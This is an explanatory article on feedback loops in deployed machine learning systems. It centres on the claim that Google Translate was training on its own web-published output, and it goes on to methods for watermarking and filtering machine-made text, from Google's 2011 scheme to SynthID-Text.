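# Feedback loops in deployed machine learning systems: the Google Translate case and the general principles

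## How a deployed model comes to learn from its own outputs

A feedback loop in machine learning occurs when a model's outputs affect the data that developers use to retrain it or to train a later model. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a film recommender influences which films people see, which in turn influences later recommenders. Similar loops occur in translation, lending, policing, medicine and chatbots. The best-known early case is Google Translate, whose developers worried that the web pages they mined for training text contained the system's own translations. Some loops make a system worse with every round of training, while others level off after a small loss in quality. A few improve the system, and developers build those on purpose.

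### Training, deployment and retraining

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training using examples. Usually, each example pairs an input with the right answer, called the label, such as a photo with its tag or a loan application with a record of whether the borrower repaid. When the model's answers are close enough to the labels, developers deploy it, meaning they use it on inputs without labels.

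The world changes after training, so a model that developers train only once becomes outdated. Google's *Production ML systems* explains that training once is simpler, while continuous training keeps up with new data but takes more resources and monitoring. Retraining means fitting a deployed model again, or building its successor, on data gathered since the last training. Each round of training, deployment and data collection is a generation. Generations can be long even when data are plentiful. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

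### Once round the loop

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of an image tagger trained on public photos and the tags people gave them. Some users let the tagger label their new photos, while others still type tags by hand. Suppose the tagger often labels female doctors as nurses, and users post those photos online with the wrong tags. When the developers scrape the web again to update the tagger, they collect its tags along with the human ones, and the next model learns the wrong tags as if people had written them. The cycle repeats when that model is released to users.

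The wrong tags are machine-made data, meaning text, images or labels that a model produced, whether or not anyone marked them as such. They are contamination when they unintentionally end up in a training set that developers believe is human-made.

Outputs can return by four main routes:

- People publish the outputs, and a later scrape of the web picks them up.
- Decisions settle what anyone records: a lender finds out who repays only among the people who received loans.
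- A prediction changes the outcome it concerns, as when a forecast of default brings a higher interest rate and the higher rate makes default likelier.
- Users' ratings become rewards in later training; OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals on ChatGPT's responses.

The publishing route has grown quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages on the crawlable web contained text that AI had generated or edited. The study sampled 5.1 million pages between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for errors in the software that detects machine-written text. The share of pages with AI text had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. It ranged from 11.6% on the few hundred most heavily linked sites to 27.5%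 on the least linked. These figures don't measure the machine-made share of any training set, because developers filter what they scrape and the study counts pages that a person wrote and a model only revised.

### Direct and hidden loops

How easily a developer can find a feedback loop depends on where it runs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) distinguishes direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. The paper describes this as hard to analyse but at least a recognisable statistical problem. Known partial remedies include making some choices at random and preventing the model from influencing some of the data.

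In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes what users click, which alters the behaviour of the second. The systems can belong to different companies. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one model can move the market from which the other learns. Hidden loops can also start inside a company, when one team writes its model's outputs to a log file and another team starts using the file as input to its own system without telling anyone. Feedback loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, which is likely when developers update their models infrequently.

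Scraped text can create either a direct or a hidden loop. A company that trains on its own old outputs has a direct loop, even if it cannot identify those outputs in the crawl. The loop is hidden when two companies' chatbots each produce web text that the other company collects.

### Which part of the system the loop changes

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops into five types by what the final decision alters. They were considering systems that judge people, such as those for lending, hiring and college admission, and checked the types against 24 papers on the subject.

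| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Non-native speakers give up a speech recogniser that serves them badly |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training or validation data | An employer learns about the skills of the candidates it hired, and of no others |
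| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate pushes a borrower into default |

Lending can contain all five types of feedback loop at once. The types also have strategic variants, in which people react to the decision rule to do better under it. For example, a student might change a real characteristic by studying harder for college, or change a measured one by only drilling for the entrance exam. Pagan and colleagues concede that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. Scraped text and user ratings fit the scheme more loosely because no one is being judged, but both alter the training data, so they are closest to the ML model type.

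The type of loop matters because loops in different places affect the same system differently. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups, one of which was less interested on average in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This time the loop ran through the measured characteristics. Each round brought accurate new information about what users liked, and the underestimate shrank to about zero.

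### Positive does not mean good

Engineers call feedback positive when it reinforces a change and negative when it counteracts one, regardless of whether the result is good or bad. Other writers use the words to mean "good" and "bad". Pagan and colleagues found a survey that labels as "negative" a loop that engineers would call positive, in which prison cuts people off from finance and so leads to more reoffending.

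*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples that show why it is useful to distinguish reinforcing from balancing feedback. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. This feedback is reinforcing, and it makes the model look accurate. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. This feedback is balancing, but the records now show a high-risk patient who did not return. A new model trained on those records without accounting for the extra care could score similar patients as safe, and the hospital might then stop giving them the care that kept them well.

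### Loop gain

Whether an error dies out or builds up depends on how much of it each generation hands to the next. That fraction is the loop gain. A simple recursion shows how it works. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from any real system:

next error = new error + (machine-made share × surviving fraction × old error)

Each training run adds some error of its own, called the new error. The machine-made share is the fraction of the training data that came from the previous model, and the surviving fraction is the fraction of that model's errors that gets past filters and corrections into the next model. Multiplying these two fractions gives the loop gain. If the gain stays below 1, the error settles at the new error divided by (1 − gain).

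Take a new error of 4% per generation, let every old error survive, and start from a model trained on human-made data alone.

| Machine-made share | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4% | 6% | 7% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 8% |
| Nine tenths | 4% | 7.6% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 26.1% | 40% |
| All | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 40% | never |

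Raising the machine-made share of the data from a half to nine tenths increases the error far more than raising it from zero to a half, which only doubles it. The increase is also slow to appear, since at nine tenths the system needs about 35 generations to come within one percentage point of its final error. Filtering lowers the error considerably. If a filter catches half the errors in the machine-made data, the nine-tenths case has a gain of 0.45 and its error settles at 7.3%.

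Taori and Hashimoto used the same arithmetic to prove an upper limit on bias. In each round, people add m examples and the model adds k. If the bias of a model's outputs never exceeds that of its training data by more than a fixed amount, then the bias after any number of rounds is at most (m + k)/m times that amount. The limit is twice the fixed amount when half the new data are machine-made, and ten times when nine tenths are. The result applies to a chosen measure of bias, such as the rate of gender mislabelling, and assumes that people keep producing data of the original kind.

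The error added by each retraining matters as much as the gain. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses language models that fit their training data perfectly, so retraining adds no error. Any steady supply of human text then eventually pulls the model back to the human distribution. If nine tenths of the data is machine-made, the initial gap halves about every seven generations. Real training adds error because data is limited and fitting is imperfect, which is why the illustration levels off above zero.

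Hardt finds the same kind of recursion where predictions change outcomes, as when a platform gives more prominence to videos that it expects people to watch for longer. The gain there can also be negative, as with traffic forecasts, where drivers crowd onto the recommended road and make the forecast wrong. If the gain is between −1 and 0, the error changes sign each round and shrinks. If it is below −1, the error still changes sign but grows, so balancing feedback can be unstable. Reinforcing feedback can also be stable in a system that moves in generations, since the recursion above is linear and reinforcing and settles whenever the gain is below 1. Pagan and colleagues write that reinforcing feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, which is too strong for systems of this kind.

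In the illustration, the gain reaches 1 only if all the data are machine-made and every error survives. For the gain to exceed 1, an error must be more frequent in the model's outputs than in its training data, which can happen when a system always gives the most common answer.

### What the recursion leaves out

The recursion treats error as one number, which is probably its worst simplification. If 95% of inputs have a gain of 0.5 and the rest have a gain of 1.1, the average gain is 0.53, well below 1, but errors on the remaining 5% grow without limit. The recursion also counts each new error as separate from the old ones, though a model may well repeat a mistake it would have made anyway. Real systems saturate before error reaches 100%, but the recursion has no upper bound, so in the bottom row of the table error passes an impossible 100% after 25 generations.

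It also assumes that the machine-made share stays constant, although that share is rising on the web, and it doesn't account for what happens to old data. Developers who keep everything they have collected dilute each new batch, which makes recovery much slower in Hardt's analysis. If human text is a tenth of each round's additions and nobody discards anything, halving the initial gap takes roughly a thousandfold increase in the number of rounds.

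Another assumption behind the recursion is that a small change in the model makes a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo point out that this is false wherever people act on a cut-off. If a doctor treats every patient above a given risk score, a difference of a hundredth of a point can decide whether a patient is treated, and the outcome can jump as a result. There may then be no stable model for retraining to reach.

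### More errors, less variety, and drift from the world

Accounts of feedback loops often use "degradation" for three different changes. The recursion covers only one of them, a rise in the share of wrong answers.

A system's outputs can become less varied without containing more errors. Suppose a word has three good translations and a system always picks the most common one. Every output is correct, but the next system trained on those outputs has only one of the three to learn from. In image-classification experiments by Taori and Hashimoto, retraining on newer data made the classifiers more accurate but also made their labels more skewed. Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality or variety under repeated training on model outputs, and researchers differ on which of these changes they mean by the term.

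Drift is a growing mismatch between the data and the world it is meant to describe. For example, once non-native speakers abandon a speech recogniser, its recordings come only from native speakers, and its measured accuracy may rise. Drift can also occur without a feedback loop. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital's population ageing. Retraining on fresh data helps with this kind of drift, but it can worsen drift that the model itself causes.

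Comparing a model's predictions with new data, the usual way to monitor it, can miss this feedback. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, study how the gap between predictions and recorded outcomes changes when predictions keep entering the data. In one regime, which they call error amplification, the gaps keep widening, and any monitor would catch this. In the other, the gaps shrink towards zero because the recorded outcomes increasingly consist of earlier predictions. This can happen to a model of house prices if buyers pay what it suggests. The model will look nearly perfect against recent sales, and its developers would need prices from buyers who never saw a prediction to find out whether it is accurate.

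## What happened at Google Translate

Google's researchers warned in 2011 that Translate could reinforce its old errors by learning from its own translations on the web. According to a popular story from the same year, Translate was spoiling its own training data, so Google closed a free service to stop it. The researchers supported their warning with numbers, but no one has shown that the rest of the story is true.

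### Learning to translate from the web

Translate launched with phrase-based statistical translation, which remained its main method until Google announced a neural network in September 2016, as Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, recount. A phrase-based system learns from parallel text, meaning passages in two languages that translate each other. It counts how often each phrase in one language lines up with each phrase in the other. In the simplest version:

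probability of a translation = times the phrase appears with that translation ÷ times the phrase appears

A second component, the language model, learns from text in the target language which sequences of words are likely. The system then picks the translation with the best combined score from the two components.

Parliaments and international bodies publish a lot of parallel text, but only in some languages. Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) reports that Franz Och, who built Google's translation team, had it search the web for human translations. The team also found good ones in the books Google was scanning.

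Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues (2010), in *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation*, describe how Google automated this search. Their program started with 2.5 billion web pages in six languages and no information about which pages belonged together. It worked in four steps:

1. An existing system, trained on European Union and United Nations documents, translated every page into English.
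2. The program listed all five-word sequences in the English versions and ignored any that occurred in more than 50 documents. Pages from different languages that shared one of the remaining sequences became candidate pairs.
3. It scored each pair by the two-word sequences the pages had in common, giving rare ones more weight. A pair survived if its score was high enough and each page was the other's best match.
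4. It went back to the original pages, matched them sentence by sentence, and dropped sentences that fitted badly, were identical on both sides or were in the wrong language.

The team used the English versions from the first step only to find matches, so rough translations were good enough. When the team weakened the Czech system used in that step by about 9 BLEU points, the final system lost less than 0.6 points. BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by how close they are to human reference translations.

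Mining helped most where official translations were scarce. For Czech, the team had 27.5 million words of official text, and the web supplied another 272 million. The BLEU score for Czech to English rose from 14.6 to 20.2 on a test of 2008 news. For French, the team already had 480 million words. The web added 4.9 billion more, but the score for French to English rose by only 1.1 points on the same kind of test.

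None of the four steps checks whether a person made the translation. Suppose an online shop puts its English product descriptions through Translate and saves the Hindi versions on its site. Google's crawler collects both, the mining program pairs them, and the next system counts Translate's word choices as examples of good Hindi. Such pages may have been easier to match than human translations, because a literal translation tends to produce much the same words as the original when it is translated back into English.

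A few repetitions can matter a lot for a rare phrase. If the human translations contain it three times, twice with the wrong meaning, two more correct examples would put the right meaning ahead. But if Google first collects 30 pages containing Translate's wrong version, it would take 32 more correct examples.

### The closure of the free API

In March 2008, Google began offering a free application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to Translate and receive translations automatically. On 26 May 2011, in *Spring cleaning for some of our APIs*, product manager Feldman listed it among 18 APIs that Google would stop developing or shut down. Feldman gave only general reasons, such as freeing resources for newer products.

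Google was more specific in a notice on the API's own page, which The Longest Now's *Google to cancel its translate API, citing 'extensive abuse'* (2011) reproduces. It said it would limit daily requests and switch the API off on 1 December because of the "substantial economic burden caused by extensive abuse". When the news site ZDNet asked for the reasons, Google replied that it had no further information to give.

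Google's terms promised to keep a retired API running for three years unless doing so could create a "substantial economic burden". The shutdown notice used the same phrase, as Dion Wiggins, who ran the translation company Asia Online, pointed out in *Analysis of the Shutdown Announcements of the Google Translate API* (2011). Google needed that phrase to close the API early, so the wording is weaker evidence of the actual burden than it seems.

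Developers protested, and within days Feldman's post had about 170 replies, nearly all about Translate. On 3 June Feldman promised a paid version but still didn't explain the abuse, as The Longest Now's *Google plans paid version of Translate API* (2011) remarked. The paid version opened on 24 August. It cost $20 per million characters, or about five cents a page, and customers could now use the API in commercial products (Chin, 2011, *Paid version of Google Translate API now open for business*). A free gadget for translating websites stayed available.

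### How the story spread

Wiggins's post came out on 1 June on eMpTy Pages, Kirti Vashee's blog about machine translation. Wiggins argued that Google was "polluting its own drinking water" because website owners were publishing unedited output from the API, Google's crawler could not easily tell it from human writing, and Google used the same crawl to improve Translate. Bad patterns would therefore gain statistical weight with each round of training.

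Wiggins presented much of this as deduction, with phrases such as "it can be assumed" and "most likely". Wiggins also suggested other motives: old translations were cluttering Google's search results, advertisers disliked poor pages, and the API was helping Facebook. Wiggins even described a different reason as "most likely", that Google preferred its free gadget. The gadget translated a page only when a visitor asked, so the crawler never saw the translation and the reader always got the latest version.

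A commenter under Slashdot's *Google Deprecates Translation API* guessed, apparently before Wiggins, that republished translations might interfere with the translation engine. The journalist James Fallows took the argument to a general audience in a June article for *The Atlantic*. In the passages quoted in Language Hat's *MACHINE TRANSLATION FOILS GOOGLE*, Fallows wrote that overuse of automatic translation "may even be making it worse". The article's summary line left out that caution and gave the flood of sloppy translations as Google's reason for closing the API.

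Later versions varied in how much they claimed. *An "Economic Burden" Google Can No Longer Bear?* (2011), a short blog post linking to Fallows, used the phrases "rumored truth" and "If true". *Problems with Automatic Translation* (2011) stated that the pollution had made it "impossible to improve the system's performance", a stronger claim than Wiggins or Fallows had made. Mother Jones' *Spammers Ruin Yet Another Cool Thing* presented the theory as Google's actual reason and credited it to Vashee. In September, The New Atlantis (2011) repeated that Google was apparently drawing more and more of its data from Translate's own output. All of these go back to the same deduction, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

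*Language Isn't A Firehose* (2011) also sided with Wiggins, while noting that he had a stake because his company sold machine translation corrected by people. It added that the languages at risk were those with few human translations online to dilute the bad ones. French or Spanish had so many good translations that bad ones would have little effect.

### Cost, spam or training data

The simplest explanation is the one Google gave, that the API cost too much to run. John Cowan, a former Google employee, argued this in a comment on Language Hat's post. He said Google was always short of computing power and network capacity, so a heavily used free service that mostly benefited spammers was an obvious thing to cut.

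Wiggins had already rejected running costs as the reason, arguing that the API carried only a fraction of Translate's traffic and cost very little compared with Search or YouTube. Neither side gave figures. Another commenter on Language Hat said they had heard that a similar service cost its owner "peanuts", but agreed with Cowan that computing resources were the likely problem.

Cowan also denied that the loop existed, arguing that Translate's output could not be corrupting its input directly because the system relied on high-quality human translations that people had chosen, such as Canadian statutes. That was probably true of the original training data, and Uszkoreit and colleagues also started from official documents. But it doesn't fit the amount of text Google was mining from the web by 2010. For German, the mined text came to 3.8 billion words, 70 times as much as the official text.

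"Abuse" could also have meant search spam. Google's terms did not allow websites to publish the API's output as content, and another article from Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google guidelines that class unreviewed automatic translation as automatically generated content. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Own Content Farm* reports that Google's search index contained Translate result pages until Google blocked its crawler from them. Translate's output had therefore reached the crawl, though the article concerns search results, not training data.

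Google's next steps don't settle the question. Charging for the API fits the cost explanation well, but Google announced the paid version only after a week of complaints, so the fee may be weak evidence of the original motive. A fee would also discourage spammers, whichever harm they were doing, but it was unlikely to stop ordinary businesses. By Wiggins's figures, a professional translation between European languages cost 8 to 20 cents a word, or $40 to $100 for a 500-word page, while Google charged five cents for the page. Selling machine translations for commercial use at that price was an odd choice if Google wanted to keep them off the web.

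The evidence for cost and spam as reasons is stronger because it comes from Google's own notice. Google's translation researchers were worried about the training data at the time, so that concern may also have contributed.

### The plug-in count

Two months after the announcement, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) described that worry in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, presented at a conference in Edinburgh in late July. Four of the five researchers, including Och, worked at Google. The team wrote that systems trained on web data would now learn partly from machine output, possibly their own, "reinforcing the errors committed by earlier versions". They proposed putting a hidden statistical mark in Translate's output so that Google could later recognise that output and leave it out of training.

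To see how large the problem was, they ran the 2010 mining program and searched the source code of the pages it found for plug-ins that translate a page and publish the result. These are the three language pairs with the highest shares:

| Language paired with English | Share of mined parallel text from pages with translation plug-ins |
|---|---|
| Tagalog | 50.6% |
| Hindi | 44.5% |
| Galician | 41.9% |

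These numbers are the best evidence that the material for a feedback loop existed. They also support the view that less-resourced languages were most exposed. Because they cover only the top three language pairs, they can't be used to judge how serious the problem was for French, German or the average language. Venugopal and colleagues also warn that the shares describe only the text that the mining program matched, not everything written online in each language.

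The count doesn't show that Google translated the pages either. The paper mentions Bing and two free translation programs, Moses and Joshua, as other possible sources. If Bing translated a Hindi page, Google would be learning another company's mistakes. The count could also be too low, because someone who pastes a translation into a page leaves no plug-in code.

Even on pessimistic assumptions, these shares would not have made errors grow without limit. If all the Tagalog plug-in text had come from Google and every error had passed unchanged into the next system, the loop gain would have been about 0.51, and the error rate would have levelled off at about twice what each training run adds. Official human translations would lower the gain. Machine translations without plug-in code would raise it, as would any tendency of the system to make a mistake more often than its training data did.

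The paper leaves open how much of this text ever trained the public version of Translate. Google next commented publicly on the problem in February 2014, when an audience member at a NASA conference at Stanford asked its director of research, Peter Norvig, about it. The Register's *Google admits 'garbage in, garbage out' translation problem* quotes his answer: "It's not a big problem yet – it could get worse". Norvig explained that Google mostly judged whole sites, keeping examples from those that looked good and throwing out the rest. Google had also tried marking its translations but had given that up as ineffective.

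Norvig's answer confirms that Google was still taking examples from the web and knew that some were its own translations. It is also the only public assessment of the damage by a senior Google figure from these years, though Norvig gave no data. The Register's article went further than its quotations, suggesting that Translate might stagnate and describing the API closure as a move against spammers polluting the web.

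The main claims in the story therefore rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google mined the web for text to train translation systems | Documented | Uszkoreit and colleagues |
| For some languages, much of the mined text was machine-made | Documented | Plug-in code found by Venugopal and colleagues |
| Most of that text came from Google Translate | Inferred | Translate was popular, but the plug-in count doesn't separate it from rival systems |
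| Google closed the API to protect its training data | Inferred | Wiggins; Google cited only abuse and cost |
| Translate's own output made later versions worse | Never shown | No published comparison |

### Did the translations get worse?

If the loop did serious harm, tests of Translate over these years might show it. The most relevant tests come from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, where two language specialists ran the same texts through Translate every year. They never published the results, so Google could not have trained Translate on them.

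*Translation technology explored* (Lotz and van Rensburg, 2014) tested Google Translate on six kinds of text, in both directions between Afrikaans and English. Five raters gave the translations an average score of 33.1% in 2010, 38.7% in 2011 and 42.8% in 2012. The average rose each year during the period when Translate was supposed to be spoiling its data. Scores for one kind of text, lecture slides, rose from 46% to 63% but then fell to 54%.

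In *Omission and other sins*, Lotz and van Rensburg (2016) added a fourth year and counted individual errors in two texts translated from Afrikaans into English. Serious errors count double in the weighted score.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture slides, errors | 71 | 60 | 48 | 56 |
| Lecture slides, weighted score | 107 | 92 | 69 | 86 |
| News report, errors | 75 | 67 | 62 | 63 |
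| News report, weighted score | 111 | 95 | 88 | 87 |

The rise in 2013 is the closest thing to a published measurement of decline in translation quality. Some mistakes were new, and others had disappeared and returned. In 2012 Translate rendered the Afrikaans for "extramarital affairs" as "foreign affairs". It had not made this mistake before and did not repeat it in 2013. It left the word for "mystify" untranslated for two years, then translated it as "demystify". Lotz and van Rensburg suggest that new training data of unpredictable quality may be the cause, and mention that some of it could be "recycled".

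That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. The slides contained only 312 words and the news report 438, and the weighted score for the news report improved slightly in 2013. Any retraining can fix some phrases and break others, even on purely human data. A more ordinary explanation for a levelling-off is that extra data was bringing smaller and smaller gains. Wiggins quotes Andreas Zollmann of Google as saying that each doubling of the translated text improved quality by only about 0.5%.

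Translate clearly improved over the longer term. Aiken (2019), in *An Updated Evaluation of Google Translate Accuracy*, repeated a 2011 test of 51 languages with the same text and found BLEU scores 34% higher. In 2020 Google reported a further average gain of 5 BLEU points across more than 100 languages, partly from better handling of errors in web data. But Google had replaced the phrase-based system by then, and it has since moved to its Gemini models, according to a thread reposted by traeai. System changes this large could mask much of the damage from contaminated data.

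No published study appears to show a lasting fall in Translate's quality between 2010 and 2014, or to trace any fall to its own output. Translate improved overall, but this doesn't show that the loop was harmless, because it might have improved faster on cleaner data. To measure the loop's effect, Google would have had to train one version with the pages Translate had produced and one without them, then test both on new human translations. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

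## Marking and filtering out machine-made text

To keep a model's old outputs out of its training data, a developer first has to find them. One way is watermarking, or hiding a mark in every output that the developer can search for later. The other is to look for signs of machine writing in unmarked text. Google gave up watermarking its translations, but watermarks have since returned in chatbots, and European law now requires AI companies to mark the text their systems generate.

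### Google's 2011 watermark

Most sentences have several good translations. Venugopal and colleagues used that freedom to leave a pattern in a translation system's word choices that readers would not notice. Their method has four steps:

1. The system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence.
2. A secret hash function turns each candidate into a string of bits. A hash function is a fixed scrambling rule: the same sentence always gives the same bits, but they look random, with about as many 1s as 0s.
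3. The program picks a candidate that has many 1s and is nearly as good as the system's first choice.
4. To test a document from the web, Google hashes its sentences in the same way, joins the bits together and counts the 1s. About half the bits of an unmarked document should be 1s, and more than half in a marked one.

The third step needs a rule for trading quality against the strength of the mark. The program gives each candidate this score and takes the highest:

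score = λ × signal − (1 − λ) × loss

The signal measures how far the candidate's bits lean towards 1s. The loss measures how much worse the system rates the candidate than its first choice. Google sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much quality it is willing to give up.

The test needs only the hash function, so Google could replace its translation system and still recognise the old system's translations. Outsiders would struggle to spot the pattern because they don't know the hash function and, since every output is marked, have no unmarked outputs for comparison.

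Suppose a document gives 1,000 bits and 560 of them are 1s. The test asks how often chance alone would produce at least that many. For x ones among n bits, the answer is the p-value:

p = sum, from i = x to n, of C(n, i) × 0.5ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to arrange i ones among n bits. An unmarked document of 1,000 bits would have 500 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8. A count of 560 is 3.8 standard deviations above that average. The probability p that an unmarked document would have at least 560 ones is about 0.00008, or about one in 12,000.

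The same proportion of ones is stronger evidence of marking in a longer document. Venugopal and colleagues called a document marked when p was below 0.05. With 56 ones in 100 bits, p is 0.14, which misses that threshold, but 527 ones in 1,000 bits are enough to meet it.

### Recall, edits and false alarms

Venugopal and colleagues treated a loss of 0.2 BLEU points as acceptable. At that loss, the test had a recall of 85% for French, meaning that it detected 85% of the marked text, counted in words. A cruder version of the marking, which chose between the top two candidates by their bits alone, raised recall to almost 90% but lowered BLEU by about 0.4 points. For Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, recall was above 90% at the 0.2-point loss.

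Those figures come from hashing whole sentences, which makes the mark fragile because all the bits for a sentence change if a website owner changes one word. The team therefore tried hashing every sequence of three to five words, so that an edit would affect only the sequences containing the changed word. In Google's patent on the method, *Watermarking of structured results and watermark generation*, an edit to one of four parts changes only 4 of 16 bits.

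With short sequences, French recall fell to 77% on unedited translations. A likely reason, given in the patent, is that candidate translations of one sentence share most of their short sequences, so their bits are similar and the program has less to choose from. Venugopal and colleagues expected short sequences to protect the mark against edits, but they didn't report a test on edited translations.

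Short sequences can also cause false alarms. A common phrase gets the same bits every time, so a document that repeats it can look marked by accident. Hashing single words made this so bad that the team dropped the idea. The threshold of 0.05 should give a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that the test wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text. The measured rates were close to that:

| Translation from English into | False positives, whole sentences | False positives, sequences of 3–5 words |
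|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| French | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Turkish | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The paper gives the French rates as 1.9% and 4.7% elsewhere, and its conclusion gives a range of 5 to 8%. The differences are small for a test of about 200,000 words per language, but they make the French figure for short sequences uncertain.

Even the weaker version could have weakened the feedback loop considerably. Suppose half of the mined text came from Google's own system. A test with 77% recall and 5% false positives would leave 11.5 machine-made passages for every 47.5 human ones, so 19% of the remaining text would be machine-made. If every error in that share survived into the next system, the loop gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.19. Errors would then settle at 1.24 times what each training run adds, instead of twice that amount without the filter.

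### Why Google gave up the mark

Norvig's remark that the mark was ineffective came without a reason in The Register, and Google doesn't seem to have published one.

The design has weaknesses that could explain the decision, though Google has not confirmed any of them. The mark would have identified only Google's own translations, and only those made after marking began. Pages translated by Bing would have stayed in the training data, along with Translate's earlier output, which might remain online for years. These two problems look the most serious because they would exist even if the test never made a mistake.

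Short pages are another likely problem. The French documents in the experiment averaged 30 sentences, while many product pages have only a few. Website owners also edit translations, possibly more heavily than the method allowed for.

### Filters that need no mark

Judging whole sites, Google's main filter, has advantages over a watermark. It works on translations from any company's system, covers old pages, and can accept or reject thousands of pages in one decision. But a respectable company can publish raw machine translations on a good-looking site, and rejecting a poor-looking site also discards any human translations on it. That loss matters most in languages that have few human translations online. Norvig did not explain how Google decided which sites looked good.

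Microsoft trained a program to make similar judgements about individual pages. In 2011 Rarrick, Quirk and Lewis, in *MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora*, described a classifier that looked at both language versions of a page. It first scored sentences on features such as:

- the number and length of words on each side
- words missing from the system's vocabulary, including words that appeared unchanged on both sides
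- the individual words and the alphabets used
- numbers and punctuation marks with no match in the other language

A second classifier then combined the sentence scores with information about the page, including its web address, its importance in Bing's search index and any trace of a translation tool in its source code.

Annotators labelled 200 page pairs for each language. The table compares the best version of the classifier with always guessing the more common answer:

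| Language paired with English | Pages, guessing | Pages, classifier | Sentences, guessing | Sentences, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71% | 86% | 83% | 87% |
| Japanese | 64% | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| Latvian | 54% | 74% | 60% | 85% |

These results probably overstate the classifier's performance, because each comes from whichever of about a dozen combinations of features scored best on a small test set. Rarrick and colleagues also found that some features revealed a page's subject. The word "argument", for example, suggested software documentation, which companies tend to have professionally translated.

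Annotators mostly judged whether a translation was fluent and accurate, so they could label a good machine translation as human and a bad human translation as machine-made. Labeling by quality is sensible for choosing training data, but it makes the classifier unreliable for estimating how much of the web had been machine-translated.

The Russian search company Yandex had a cleverer test for the output of phrase-based systems, which move their stored phrases around very little. *Building a Web-based parallel corpus and filtering out machine-translated text*, by Antonova and Misyurev, describes a program that translated the original again without reordering phrases, favoring word sequences that appeared in the translation found online. If the result was close to the found translation, another phrase-based system had probably produced that translation. Otherwise, it was probably the work of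 a human translator who had used freer wording or a different word order.

They measured closeness with BLEU and tested the method on 245 Russian–English passages that annotators had labelled. Every sentence in passages scoring below 25 was translated by a human. With a cut-off at 33, the filter kept 90.1% of the human sentences, and 94.1% of the sentences it kept were human. The filter reduced the machine-made share of the collected text from about 35% to 5%.

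The method depends on translation systems being bad at reordering words. Antonova and Misyurev expected it to work less well for languages with similar word order, where phrase-based systems rarely had to reorder anything. Neural systems reorder words freely, so the method is probably of little use for detecting their output. Even people had trouble identifying edited machine translations. Two annotators disagreed about whether a machine had produced 4 of 27 documents, and 3 of those 4 were edited machine translations.

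### Watermarks in chatbots

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind that works through this random draw.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of a single random draw. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a set of scoring rules, and each rule gives every token a 0 or a 1. With three rules, the program draws eight tokens, possibly with repeats, according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The token with the higher score under the first rule wins each pair, and ties are settled at random. The second rule decides the next round and the third decides the final, whose winner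 becomes the next token in the text. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds.

Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores and average them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5 and marked text scores higher. The detector doesn't need to run the language model, so it takes little enough computation to use on large collections.

Google's 2011 method sometimes chose a slightly worse translation to strengthen the mark. The standard version of SynthID-Text avoids this because, averaged over the random scores, each token is as likely to be chosen as it would be without the mark.

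The mark needs uncertainty, however. If the model is sure of the next token, all the contestants are the same and the tournament changes nothing. A simplified case with one round and two possible words shows how quickly the signal fades. The last column gives the number of such choices needed for the average to reach three standard deviations above chance:

| Probabilities of the two words | Average score of the winner | Choices needed |
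|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.625 | 144 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.545 | about 1,100 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.505 | about 92,000 |

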